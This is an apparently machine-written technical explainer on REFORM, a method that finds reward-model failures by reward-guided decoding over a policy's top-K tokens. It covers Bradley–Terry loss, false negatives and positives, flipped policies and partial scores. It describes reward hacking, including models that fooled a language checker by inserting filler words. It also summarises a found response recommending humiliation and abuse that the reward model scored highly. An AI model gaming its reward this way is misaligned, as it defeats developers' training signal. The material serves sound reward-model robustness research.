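# Searching for reward-model failures by reward-guided decoding over the top-K tokens

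## What a reward model does and what counts as its failure

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers need such a model because human raters cannot judge every response that a language model produces during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgements on a limited set of responses and fit a reward model to those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model that produces the responses is called the policy.

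The same reward model can also be used after training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to one prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. A reward model can also filter out responses that score too low. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik (2026) examined how benchmark scores relate to usefulness in best-of-N sampling and PPO training. Some reward models judge in words instead of outputting only a number, such as the one in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which treats reward modelling as reasoning. The search for failures described here needs a numeric score to lower, so it targets scalar models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), these range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and each computes its score in a single pass through the network.

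One way to look for a reward model's mistakes is to search for good responses that it scores as bad. A well-behaved language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step the search picks, from the most likely next tokens, one that lowers the reward. If the finished response is still good, the reward model has scored it wrongly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, a preprint of 8 July 2025, introduced REFORM, a method of this kind that also retrains the reward model on the failures it finds. By January 2026 the paper had been retitled *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, and a version appeared under that title at a workshop of the AAAI conference. That version adds experiments on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, to the original ones on Mistral 7B. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) then published the paper under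 the new title as a long paper at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

The paper's example is a prompt asking how to make a bomb. A well-behaved model's likely openings include a warning that this is dangerous. The search keeps to such openings but steers towards "It's DANGEROUS to make a BOMB", which is still a warning but gets a low reward.

### Training on pairs

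People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one, so each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y₊ and a non-preferred response y₋. REFORM's experiments use two public datasets, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data (about 42,500 training pairs) and PKU BeaverTails (about 75,000). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the Anthropic data were collected. Crowdworkers talked with a model and at every turn chose the more helpful of two responses, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour.

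To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that y₊ beats y₋ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

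loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

Taking the logarithm first and averaging afterwards makes this an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Pathmanathan and Huang give an example in which the preferred response has a reward of 3.28 and the non-preferred one 2.08. The difference is 1.20, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 0.77, so the loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26. If the rewards were swapped, the difference would be −1.20, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.47. If the preferred response's reward were higher by 4, the loss would be 0.02.

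Each pair corrects the model in proportion to one minus the probability the model assigns to the labeled preference, which is 0.77 for the swapped pair, 0.23 for the pair as it stands, and 0.02 for the pair with the wide gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* likens this to a built-in focus on hard examples. A pair therefore has little effect on training once the model confidently orders it correctly.

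The loss depends only on the difference between rewards, so their absolute level is arbitrary. Adding 10 to both rewards in the example leaves the loss at 0.26. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a raw score does not measure absolute quality, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not change any predicted preference. A filter that drops everything under a fixed score therefore relies on information that the comparisons did not provide. The book adds that the rewards are underdetermined where the data give no coverage, and a search for failures is most likely to succeed there.

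### Next-token probabilities and perplexity

To choose each next token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. Suppose that after "I can't help with" it gives "that" a probability of 0.6, "this" 0.25, and "illegal" 0.05, with the rest divided among thousands of other tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here "that". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "that" 60% of the time. The top-K set is the K most likely tokens at the current step, so for K = 2 it contains "that" and "this". REFORM's search chooses from this set, on the assumption that a well-behaved model's most likely tokens tend to continue a well-behaved response.

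Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a finished text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has low perplexity, and misspellings or random characters raise it. Pathmanathan and Huang compute it with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and convert it into a "readability" score, (400 − perplexity) / 400, which is 0.9 for a text with a perplexity of 40 and zero for one with 400. Neither figure measures whether a response is any good, since a fluent recipe for fraud can have a very low perplexity.

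### False negatives and false positives

Pathmanathan and Huang define a failure by adding a new response to a labelled pair. Write y₊′ for a new response that belongs with the preferred ones and y₋′ for one that belongs with the non-preferred ones. The reward model fails in either of these cases:

- False negative: r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋). A good response scores below the non-preferred response to the same prompt.
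- False positive: r(x, y₋′) > r(x, y₊). A bad response scores above the preferred response to the same prompt.

The search generates a new response from the prompt rather than lightly editing the old one, although the paper calls the new responses "perturbed" versions of the old ones. The false negatives printed in the paper share almost nothing with the originals except the topic.

A response counts as a reward-model failure only if it is unambiguously preferred or unambiguously non-preferred and its reward contradicts that class. Anyone with access to the reward model can check for the contradiction by comparing two numbers. Deciding which class the response belongs to takes a judgement about the text, which cannot come from the reward model under test.

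An invented example shows how much depends on that judgement. The prompt asks how to get a red-wine stain out of a cotton shirt. The preferred response (blot it, rinse it in cold water, wash it with detergent) has a reward of 2.0, and the non-preferred one ("Just buy a new shirt") has a reward of −0.5. A search then finds three more responses.

| Response found | Reward | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
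| "Hold the stain over a candle until it fades." | −3.0 | bad | The low score is right |
| "BLOT it!! rinse COLD, then Detergent and wash" | −1.2 | good | False negative |
| "Rinse in cold water, then wash as usual." | 0.4 | good | No failure: still above −0.5 |

The candle has the lowest reward, but the reward model is correct there, so anyone who ranked the finds by reward alone would first report a case that isn't a failure. A negative reward doesn't show a failure either, because adding 5 to all five rewards would make them all positive without changing the loss on the pair or the results in the table.

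REFORM's own examples are less clear-cut. One prompt asks how to attack a bank's computers to move market prices. Both labelled responses comply, and they are the pair from the worked example, with rewards of 3.28 and 2.08. The search found a refusal, full of stray capitals and spelling mistakes, with a reward of −1.21. If harmlessness comes first, this is a convincing false negative, but the refusal is a better kind of response than either labelled one. "Preferred" in these data means only that an annotator liked one response more than the other, and both may have been bad.

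That matters more for the false positives, where the printed example concerns stealing personal data. Both labelled responses again comply, with rewards of 3.375 and 2.84. The response found by the search also complies, in misspelt English, and its reward is 6.03, so the inequality holds by a wide margin. But the preferred response recommends much the same crimes, so it is hard to call the new one *clearly* worse, except in its spelling. The example shows only that the reward model scores one harmful answer well above another.

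Pathmanathan and Huang tested their original reward model on 512 held-out pairs from each collection, and it scored the preferred response higher in 63.28% of the Anthropic pairs and 68.75% of the BeaverTails pairs. In roughly a third of cases, the human-preferred response therefore satisfies the false-negative inequality before any search. Some of these cases will be real errors, and others will be pairs on which a second annotator would have disagreed with the first. A count of failures found by search means little until one subtracts this base rate.

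### What each error costs

PPO and similar algorithms make high-reward responses more probable. This assumes, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains, that the reward is a proxy for a true objective and that raising the reward should also raise the true objective. When the policy produces a false positive, training makes that response more likely even though raising its reward doesn't serve the true objective. The policy can end up exploiting the flaw and never learn the intended behaviour, which is how Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. With a false negative, training makes a good response less likely, or at least doesn't reinforce it.

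It is still unclear how bad this is in practice. Some evidence comes from a related setting, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program such as a test suite marks each answer right or wrong. Errors are simpler to define there because each answer is judged on its own, not against a second response. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines a false positive as an incorrect solution that earns a positive reward, and a false negative as a correct solution that earns zero or less.

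*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case of false negatives, using a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Training slowed but did not collapse. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector, after which task performance could improve. Both models could get around the error, but when a checker rejects every answer in a domain, the policy gets no useful signal there, and training on that domain can at best plateau.

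The evidence suggests that false positives do less harm than discussions of reward hacking imply. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites for code that always accept certain wrong programs. These errors lowered performance on held-out tests by an average of 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of wrong programs that the suites accepted did not grow during training in any of three model families, so the policies apparently were not learning to produce them.

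I would not carry that result over to reward models, though.

A scalar reward has no upper limit, unlike a test suite's result, which can be no better than a pass. The misspelt answer about stolen data scored 2.66 points above the preferred response, and nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss prevents a policy from raising its reward further with answers of the same kind.

In best-of-N sampling, false positives and false negatives have very different effects. One false positive among sixteen responses can be enough to determine which is selected. A false negative lowers the quality of the selected response only if it was the best of the sixteen, and then only by the difference in quality between it and the response selected instead. False negatives do more harm in a filter, which discards the good response regardless of the alternatives.

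## Choosing the policy and the candidate tokens

An unrestricted search for low-reward text will mostly find bad responses, such as threats, gibberish and dangerous advice, which a competent reward model correctly scores low. The problem gets worse as the reward model improves, because fewer of its low scores are mistakes. A search for false negatives therefore needs something besides the reward to keep its responses good. REFORM uses the policy that proposes the tokens for this purpose.

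### How much of a low score is error

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the reward is a response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Across all the text that a search could produce, quality has a standard deviation of 2 and error a standard deviation of 1. The variances are then 4 and 1, so error makes up 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%, of the variance in reward.

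On average, error also makes up 20% of any particular low score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives this split for the selection of high rewards, and it holds for low rewards too because normal distributions are symmetric. With both averages set to zero:

expected quality at reward r = r × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

A response with a reward of −3 has an expected quality of −2.4, and error accounts for the other −0.6, so the search has mostly found a bad response.

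Now suppose that restricting the candidates cuts the standard deviation of quality to 0.5 and leaves the error unchanged. The variance is then 0.25 for quality and 1 for error, so the error's share of the total rises to 80%. A response that scores 3 points below the average of this narrower set is, on average, only 0.6 points below the set's average quality.

| | All text | Narrowed candidates |
|---|---|---|
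| Standard deviation of quality | 2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of error | 1 | 1 |
| Share of a low score due to error | 20% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and quality | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Random pairs that the reward orders correctly | 85% | 65% |
| Responses scoring at least 3 below average | 9% | 0.4% |

The correlations come from a formula in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), 1 / √(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the quality. The share of correctly ordered pairs follows from the assumptions in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which treats the two responses in a test pair as independent draws, each with its own error. The last row shows that the restriction makes very low scores more than twenty times rarer, and so harder for the search to find.

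Under the same assumptions, REFORM's own reward models, which ordered 63% of the held-out Anthropic pairs and 69% of the BeaverTails pairs correctly, have error shares of roughly 84% and 69% before any narrowing. The shares for unrestricted text would be lower, because some of the measured error comes from the annotators and two responses to one prompt probably differ less in quality than two texts picked at random. Still, these reward models are weak, so their mistakes are easier to find than those of a strong one.

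A good policy also raises the average quality of the candidates, which may matter more than the narrowing. Suppose a response is good if its quality is above 0. If all text averages 0, a response with a reward of −1 has only a 19% chance of being good. If the narrowed candidates average 2, a response with the same reward has a better than 99% chance of being good. The low reward is therefore almost certainly a false negative in the second case, but probably not in the first.

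All of this assumes that the error is independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works out what happens when it isn't. In the unrestricted case above, a correlation of +0.5 between quality and error would raise the error's share of a low score from 20% to 29%. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce it to zero, because bad responses would tend to get too much reward, and one that still scored low would have to be very bad. The paper also proves that if quality varies more than error, optimising the reward optimises quality too, whatever the correlation. Likewise, pushing the reward down also pushes expected quality down as long as the candidates vary more in quality than in error. If they vary less in quality than in error, expected quality still falls with the reward when quality and error are independent, though more slowly, but a strong enough negative correlation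 can make it rise instead.

Real reward models don't follow the normal model exactly. If they did, true quality would always rise with reward, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments in which it rose and then fell. The paper concludes that either the errors have some other distribution or a different mechanism caused the fall. The percentages above therefore show the direction of the effect but aren't reliable estimates of how many of a search's finds are real.

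The illustration also assumes that the error stays the same when the candidates narrow, which favors the method. The text an aligned policy is likely to produce resembles the reward model's training data, so the reward model should make smaller errors on it. If the error's standard deviation also fell to 0.5, its share of the variance would be 50% instead of 80%.

### Aligned and flipped policies

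To find false negatives, Pathmanathan and Huang start with an aligned policy, a language model that tends to produce preferred responses, and take its top 5 tokens at each step (K = 5). They call these candidates "a proxy for preferred token continuations". The search then picks one of the five using a formula that favors low reward and high probability under the policy.

For false positives, a flipped policy proposes the five tokens, and the search instead favours those that raise the reward. Restricting the search to these tokens is just as necessary here because, with a good reward model, an unrestricted search for high rewards would mostly find good responses.

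During the search, only the restriction to the top-K tokens keeps the response in its class. Neither the token-by-token procedure in the workshop version of the paper nor the published code includes a separate test of class, although the workshop version describes a search for text that is likely under a "seed policy" and contradicts the reward model, subject to a "lightweight constraint" that the text stays in its class. The paper's opening figure sorts possible first tokens of a response to the bomb prompt, including "Sure", into aligned, non-aligned and neutral, and shows the search working on the aligned ones. The procedure has no such sorting step, so it takes the top five tokens regardless of category.

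One of the two ways to get an aligned policy is to train it on the preference data, for instance to imitate the preferred responses. Its behaviour is then only as good as those responses. In the bank-attack example from BeaverTails, the preferred response helps the attacker, and a policy that imitated it closely would do the same. The search still produced a refusal for that prompt, so refusing tokens must have been among the five candidates at the steps where they were needed.

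A flipped policy can be trained the same way by swapping the labels on every pair. This works well only where the labels were right and the two responses differ in quality. If annotators mislabelled a fifth of the pairs, a fifth of the swapped pairs train the policy to prefer the better response. The policy also learns several kinds of badness at once. In the Anthropic data, some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harm, so a flipped policy may learn to be vague on one prompt and dangerous on another.

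A flipped policy can still produce something much worse than either labelled response. In one example from the workshop version, a user asks how to make a partner feel inferior so that they give up their views. Both labelled responses advise against it, and the Qwen reward model scored them 0.50 and 0.03. The search found a response that recommends sarcasm, humiliation and even physical abuse, with a reward of 4.16. Both labelled responses are harmless, so swapping their labels could not have taught the policy to write this, and it presumably learned the behaviour from other pairs. This is a more convincing false positive than the stolen-data example, where every response was harmful.

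### Steering a policy instead of training it

The second way to get either policy is to leave a language model as it is and steer it while it writes. *GenARM* (2024), a paper about this kind of steering, gives the formula that most such methods approximate:

log π_steered(y | x) = log π_base(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the unchanged model gives response y to prompt x, a larger β gives the reward less weight, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, if one response's reward is 2 points higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 7.4. The formula applies to complete responses, so a method that steers the choice of single tokens needs to estimate the reward for unfinished text. *GenARM* notes that the available estimates are either inaccurate or require a lot of computation.

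Steering avoids training an extra model, and Pathmanathan and Huang present it as a replacement for training. But it has a serious drawback in this setting if the reward model that steers the policy is also the one under test. Pathmanathan and Huang appear to intend this, since they describe aligning the policy "using the reward model".

Suppose the reward model scores a good response 4 points too low. With β = 1, steering by that reward makes the response about 55 times less likely, relative to the others, than a correct reward would. The steered policy then tends to leave the tokens that lead to false negatives out of its top five, so the search has to find low-scoring responses using candidates selected for high scores. A flipped policy that avoids high rewards tends instead to leave out the tokens that lead to false positives, because false positives have high rewards.

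Steering the policy with the reward model under test also creates a logical problem, because the policy is supposed to judge the class of a response independently of that model. Steering with a second reward model would avoid this, provided that it makes different mistakes. Training the policy on the preference data is a partial solution, since the policy and the reward model then learn from the same pairs and may share whatever errors those pairs contain. Pathmanathan and Huang state that their search works with both trained and steered policies, but their main comparison plots one REFORM result for each class of response, so it doesn't show which kind of policy finds more real failures.

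The choice of policy also limits the kinds of failure the search can find. With the Qwen 14B reward model, the search found several refusals written in Chinese. One, a fluent refusal to explain how to sell LSD to a police officer, scored −0.60, while the response that gave the advice scored 1.23. Pathmanathan and Huang describe this as a multilingual weakness of Qwen models that Mistral models did not show. But the search could produce Chinese only because Chinese tokens were among the policy's five most likely at some step. The published code passes token IDs directly from the policy to the reward model, so the two need the same vocabulary. If the Qwen experiment used that code, its policy must have been a Qwen model or one with a compatible vocabulary. The Mistral reward model might have the same weakness, but a search whose policy never proposes Chinese tokens would not reveal it.

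The paper calls the method "black box", which is true in that the search needs no access to either model's weights or gradients. But it does need the policy's ranked tokens and their probabilities at every step, so it would not work with a service that returns only finished text.

### Likely tokens and bad responses

A sequence of likely tokens can still be a bad response. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia. An aligned policy writes "It is", and its five most likely next tokens are "not", "dangerous", "never", "extremely" and "safe". The first four lead to a good answer. A competent reward model gives "safe" the lowest reward, so a search for low rewards picks it. The policy then predicts what usually follows "It is safe", so its likely tokens continue the bad answer.

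A policy can be very safe in normal use and still have such tokens among its candidates in most responses. Suppose that one step in a hundred has a candidate that would turn a good response into a bad one, that the policy gives this candidate a probability of 0.1%, and that each response has 100 tokens. Ordinary sampling would pick such a candidate in about one response in a thousand. But 63% of responses would contain at least one step where one was available, and the search picks it whenever it lowers the score enough.

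An aligned policy that refuses a harmful request nearly every time can still have "Sure" among its five most likely first tokens. The probabilities might be 90% for "I", 5% for "No", 2% for "It", 1% for "You" and 0.4% for "Sure". If the reward model has correctly learned to penalise compliance, "Sure" is likely to lower the reward most. If the reward model wrongly prefers compliance, the search avoids "Sure" and writes a refusal, which is then a false negative. Restricting the search to the top K tokens therefore works best on prompts where the reward model is already wrong about which class of response is better. Where the reward model is right, the search tends towards bad responses, just as an unrestricted search would.

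Responses can also become incoherent without switching to the opposite class. In another example with the Qwen reward model, the prompt asks how to obtain a bank loan by fraud. The search found a response that explains in Chinese what a loan application usually involves, mentions that fraud is illegal, and repeatedly inserts the Chinese word for "ring" before and during a refusal. Its reward is −3.15, against 2.94 for the labelled response that explains how to commit the fraud. The refusal is safer than the fraud advice, but much of it is nonsense. It therefore fails Pathmanathan and Huang's requirement that a failure belong *unambiguously* to its class, although all its tokens came from the permitted set.

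### Rank or probability

K limits a token's rank but not its probability. At the start of a sentence, the five most likely tokens might have probabilities of 14%, 11%, 9%, 7% and 6%. All five are ordinary choices, and K = 5 excludes many other ordinary choices. But in the middle of a word, such as after "illeg", the token "al" might have a probability of 99.6% and the fifth candidate 0.01%. With K = 5, the search may choose that fifth token even though the policy would write it only once in ten thousand tries.

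This probably explains much of the odd spelling in REFORM's examples. The refusal to the bank prompt contains "CybeaR AttaCK" and "IleaGAl", and a refusal to suggest a shampoo prank warns of a "bad rabbbiath". A policy that has written "Cyb" will almost always continue with "er", so any other continuation must be one to which it gives a very low probability. The printed preferred responses contain slips such as "eb compromises", so the policy may have learned to make a few errors from training on such text, but it is unlikely to have learned "rabbbiath" that way.

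The alternative is to set a minimum probability. With a minimum of 5%, only "al" remains after "illeg", so there are no alternatives to search at that step. At the start of the sentence, all five tokens remain, along with any others above the limit. Another common rule, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 90%. It would also keep only "al" in the first case, but might keep dozens of tokens in the second. The reward model must score each candidate separately, so the amount of computation would vary a lot from step to step. REFORM's published code includes top-p but sets it to 1.0, which excludes nothing.

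The two rules can be combined by taking at most five tokens and dropping any below the minimum probability. This would limit the computation and remove most of the broken words, but it would also remove "Sure" at 0.4% and the dangerous token at 0.1%. A bad token with a probability of 10% would remain, and a policy trained on preferred responses that often comply could well give some bad tokens that much probability. The formula that picks among the five also favours likelier tokens, but a large enough drop in reward can outweigh that preference, whereas the minimum excludes a token whatever its reward.

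A cut-off would also remove many of the failures that REFORM reports. Stray capitals, misspellings and perhaps the switch to Chinese depend on tokens that a strict limit might exclude, and the reward model seems to make large mistakes on such text because it was rare in the training data. Whether those mistakes matter depends on the source of the text being scored. A policy in training will seldom produce "CybeaR AttaCK", so a developer who cares only about training loses little by excluding it. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that reward models also rank content from other sources, which people may have altered. For that use, the strange spellings are a realistic test.

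## Scoring and picking each token

At each step the policy proposes five tokens and the search picks one. The best choice is the token that will give the finished response the lowest reward, but the rest of the response doesn't exist yet. In equations 3 to 7 of their paper, Pathmanathan and Huang start from an ideal rule and replace it with one that can be computed in practice. The equations appear below in simplified notation, where x is the prompt, s is the response so far, v is a candidate token, and r is the reward model under test.

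### From the final reward to the partial score

Equation 3 defines the candidates, and equation 4 gives the ideal rule for choosing among them:

(3) V = the K tokens v with the highest probability π(v | x, s)

(4) pick the v in V that minimises E[r(x, s + v + rest)]

The E stands for an average over all the ways the response could continue, weighted by how likely each one is. If a token leads to three equally likely endings with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, its value is 2.

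Computing this average exactly is infeasible because, with five candidates per step and 100 tokens left to write, there are 5¹⁰⁰ possible endings, a number with 70 digits. Sampling endings would give an estimate, but even ten per candidate means 50 at every step. For a 512-token response, that is 25,600 endings and about 6.5 million tokens, which the search then discards.

An average may also be the wrong target, because the search keeps lowering the reward after this step, so the rest of the response won't be typical of the policy. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give an example from the more usual setting, where the aim is a high reward. One opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a rule based on averages picks the second opening and never reaches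 6. They propose scoring each opening by the highest reward it can lead to.

A failure search should not score each opening by its lowest-scoring ending, although reversing the signs in the same argument would suggest it. The lowest-scoring ending is often a bad response that is correctly given a low score. An aligned policy seldom writes such endings, so they have little effect on an average over its continuations. The average in equation 4 therefore suits a search for false negatives better than it suits a search for good responses.

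Equation 5 drops the rest of the response altogether:

(5) pick the v in V that minimises r(x, s + v)

To compute the partial score, the reward model evaluates the unfinished response as if it were complete, so each candidate needs only one reward-model call. Pathmanathan and Huang call this approach theoretically imperfect but viable, citing *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) as evidence.

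### Earlier uses of reward-guided decoding

ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, has the opposite aim to REFORM. It raises the reward of a language model's responses while the model writes them, which avoids the cost of retraining the model. For each of the k most likely tokens, it computes

s(v) = LM(v | context) + w · r(context + v)

where LM is the language model's own score for the token and w is the weight on the partial score. The greedy version takes the token with the highest total. A second version draws a token at random, with probabilities that rise with the total.

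Khanov and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the Anthropic data. Their reward model ordered 74.58% of validation pairs correctly. With w = 1.5 and k = 10, the greedy version raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding. That percentage means little, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. The paper gives ARGS's average reward as 6.87, which implies about 5.75 for the baseline. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the gap between them unchanged but reduce the percentage gain to about 7%.

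Those scores came from the same reward model that guided the search. In a more independent test, GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and rated the ARGS response at least as good as the greedy one in 64.33% of cases. It rated ARGS at least as good as ordinary top-k sampling in 54.33% of cases, so it preferred the sampled response almost half the time.

ARGS is still a standard baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs it with 25 candidates and a weight of 0.5 or 1.0. In later comparisons, ARGS has some effect, but scoring finished responses works better. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the results with a separate reward model, and *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran ARGS on the Anthropic data with Llama-3.2-3B.

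| Average reward | Without guidance | ARGS | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Rashid and colleagues) | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.2 (N = 10) |
| UltraFeedback prompts (Rashid and colleagues) | −0.18 | 0.01 | 1.15 (N = 10) |
| Anthropic data (Xie and colleagues) | 2.35 | 2.51 | 3.03 (N = 16) |

Other methods estimate the average in equation 4 instead of replacing it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced controlled decoding, in which a second model learns to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. During training, the language model writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and the second model learns to predict each response's score from every beginning of that response. A variant that needs no new responses trains the second model so that its prediction at one token equals its average prediction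 over the possible next tokens. Only the prediction at the last token has to match an actual reward.

Transfer Q*, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, also estimates future reward, using an already aligned language model. GenARM learns a reward for every token, so its reward model is built to score unfinished text. Huang co-wrote both papers, so the REFORM team knew the alternatives well. The team's stated reason for using the partial score is that it takes less computation.

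Another argument for the simpler partial score is that it at least comes from the reward model under test, and the search can use it immediately with any policy that shares the vocabulary. A second model makes its own mistakes, and Rashid and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that controlled decoding has to retrain its predictor for every new language model.

### How reliable partial scores are

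The Bradley–Terry loss only uses complete responses, so it doesn't determine the score of an unfinished one. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained this way can give an unfinished response any score. Their example is a model that outputs 0 for every unfinished response and the correct reward for every complete one. Its training loss is as low as that of a model with sensible partial scores. In a search with this model, all five candidates would tie at nearly every step, and the choice would then depend only on the policy's probabilities.

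Real reward models are unlikely to be that extreme, since an unfinished response often looks like a short finished one, but they can still judge unfinished responses poorly. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trained seven reward models in the usual way, with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. They picked the preferred response in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs when given complete responses, but in only 48.0% to 60.1% when given the first half of each response. Guessing would give 50%.

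The first halves of the responses contain enough information for better predictions. Nikulkov added terms to the training loss that push the score at every token towards the final score, and models of the same sizes then picked the preferred response from the first halves in 57.6% to 88.9% of pairs. Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. Developers could train their reward models this way, but it doesn't help test an existing model, because the extra training changes the model.

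The ordinary models' scores also jumped from one token to the next, typically by about 1 point in the steadiest model and 3 points in the least steady. In one example, a response lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's score moved erratically throughout the list. The score of the model with the extra training terms fell sharply at the wrong number, as a useful partial score should.

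Xie and colleagues did a similar test on the Anthropic data. Reward models scored the beginning of the preferred response higher in 57% of pairs when given five tokens and in 60% when given 50. Accuracy fell less than in Nikulkov's experiments because complete responses in this collection are also hard to rank, and REFORM's own reward model ranked only 63% of pairs correctly. The text itself is also part of the difficulty. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judged the same beginnings, their judgements matched the label of the complete pair in fewer than 45% of cases at five tokens and fewer than 65% at 50.

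The weakness at five tokens is a particular problem for this search because the first few tokens often determine whether a response refuses or complies, and partial scores are least informative at that point.

Two papers report better results. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found a correlation between partial and final scores of 0.51 after one block of tokens and 0.97 after three, using 50 prompts from the Anthropic data. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and the score of the whole response. Some of its responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical.

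We can learn little about the search from these correlations. Some prompts tend to get higher-scoring responses than others, and the partial score will usually reflect that. Partial and final scores would then be correlated across prompts even if the partial score could not rank two responses to the same prompt. A long partial response also contains most of the finished text, so a correlation close to 1 after three blocks isn't surprising.

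The search is a harder task than any of these tests because its five texts differ only in the last token. But an error that all five candidates share cancels out. For example, if the reward model took 2 points off every unfinished sentence, the ranking would stay the same.

Unfinished words are different because they affect only some candidates. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) warns that a partial response can get a lower score just because it stops mid-word. This error is fairly harmless for a method like ARGS, since it steers the search towards complete words. But REFORM looks for low scores when it searches for false negatives, so it will favour tokens that leave a word unfinished or broken. If the next token completes the word, the low score may disappear, and then the search has gained nothing.

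ARGS's results also show the limits of partial scores. As Khanov and colleagues increased the weight w, the average reward rose, then began to fall. If partial scores predicted final rewards well, giving them more weight should not make the final reward worse. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward over the response as a whole.

Bad partial scores make REFORM miss failures, but they don't make it report failures that aren't there, because it counts a false negative only after scoring the complete response. A reward model whose partial scores are mostly noise could therefore appear more robust than one with informative partial scores, only because its scores guide the search less well. This makes it risky to rank reward models by how many failures the search finds in each.

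### Balancing reward against likelihood

Pathmanathan and Huang note that minimising the partial score alone can produce incoherent text, even with candidates from the top-K set. Equation 6 therefore adds the token's log-probability, with a weight α:

(6) pick the v in V that minimises r(x, s + v) − α · log π(v | x, s)

The logarithm of a token's probability is zero when the probability is 100% and more negative for less likely tokens. Subtracting it therefore adds a penalty. Before weighting, this penalty is 0.11 for a token with a probability of 90% and 4.61 for one with a probability of 1%.

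The workshop version of the paper prints the equation with this minus sign. The later preprint prints a plus, so that the rule *favours* unlikely tokens. The plus is almost certainly a misprint, since Pathmanathan and Huang introduce the term as a way to keep the text fluent. The formula that opens the workshop version also rewards likely text. In equation 7, the rule for false positives, a plus sign is correct:

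(7) pick the v in V that maximises r(x, s + v) + α · log π⁻(v | x, s)

Here π⁻ is the flipped policy. The rule picks the token with the highest total, so a high reward and a high probability should both add to that total.

The minus sign also follows from a token-by-token version of the steering formula in *GenARM*. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the best compromise between raising the expected final reward and staying close to the original policy gives each token a probability proportional to

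p(v) · exp(λ · F(v))

where p(v) is the policy's probability, F(v) is the expected final reward after token v, and λ is the weight on the reward. To lower the reward instead, replace F with −F. The logarithm of the expression is then log p(v) − λ · F(v), and the token that maximises this also minimises F(v) − (1/λ) · log p(v). That is equation 6 with a minus sign, with α = 1/λ and the partial score in place of F.

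An invented decoding step shows how much the sign matters. The response so far is "Making a bomb is", and each candidate word counts as one token. The reward model wrongly penalises capital letters. The last three columns give the value that the rule minimises, so it picks the word with the lowest number in each column.

| Candidate | Probability | Partial score | Minus sign, α = 0.5 | Minus sign, α = 1 | Plus sign, α = 2 |
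|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "illegal" | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.05 | **1.11** | 0.79 |
| "ILLEGAL" | 0.05 | −1.0 | **0.50** | 2.00 | −6.99 |
| "dangerous" | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.46 | 4.41 | −7.32 |
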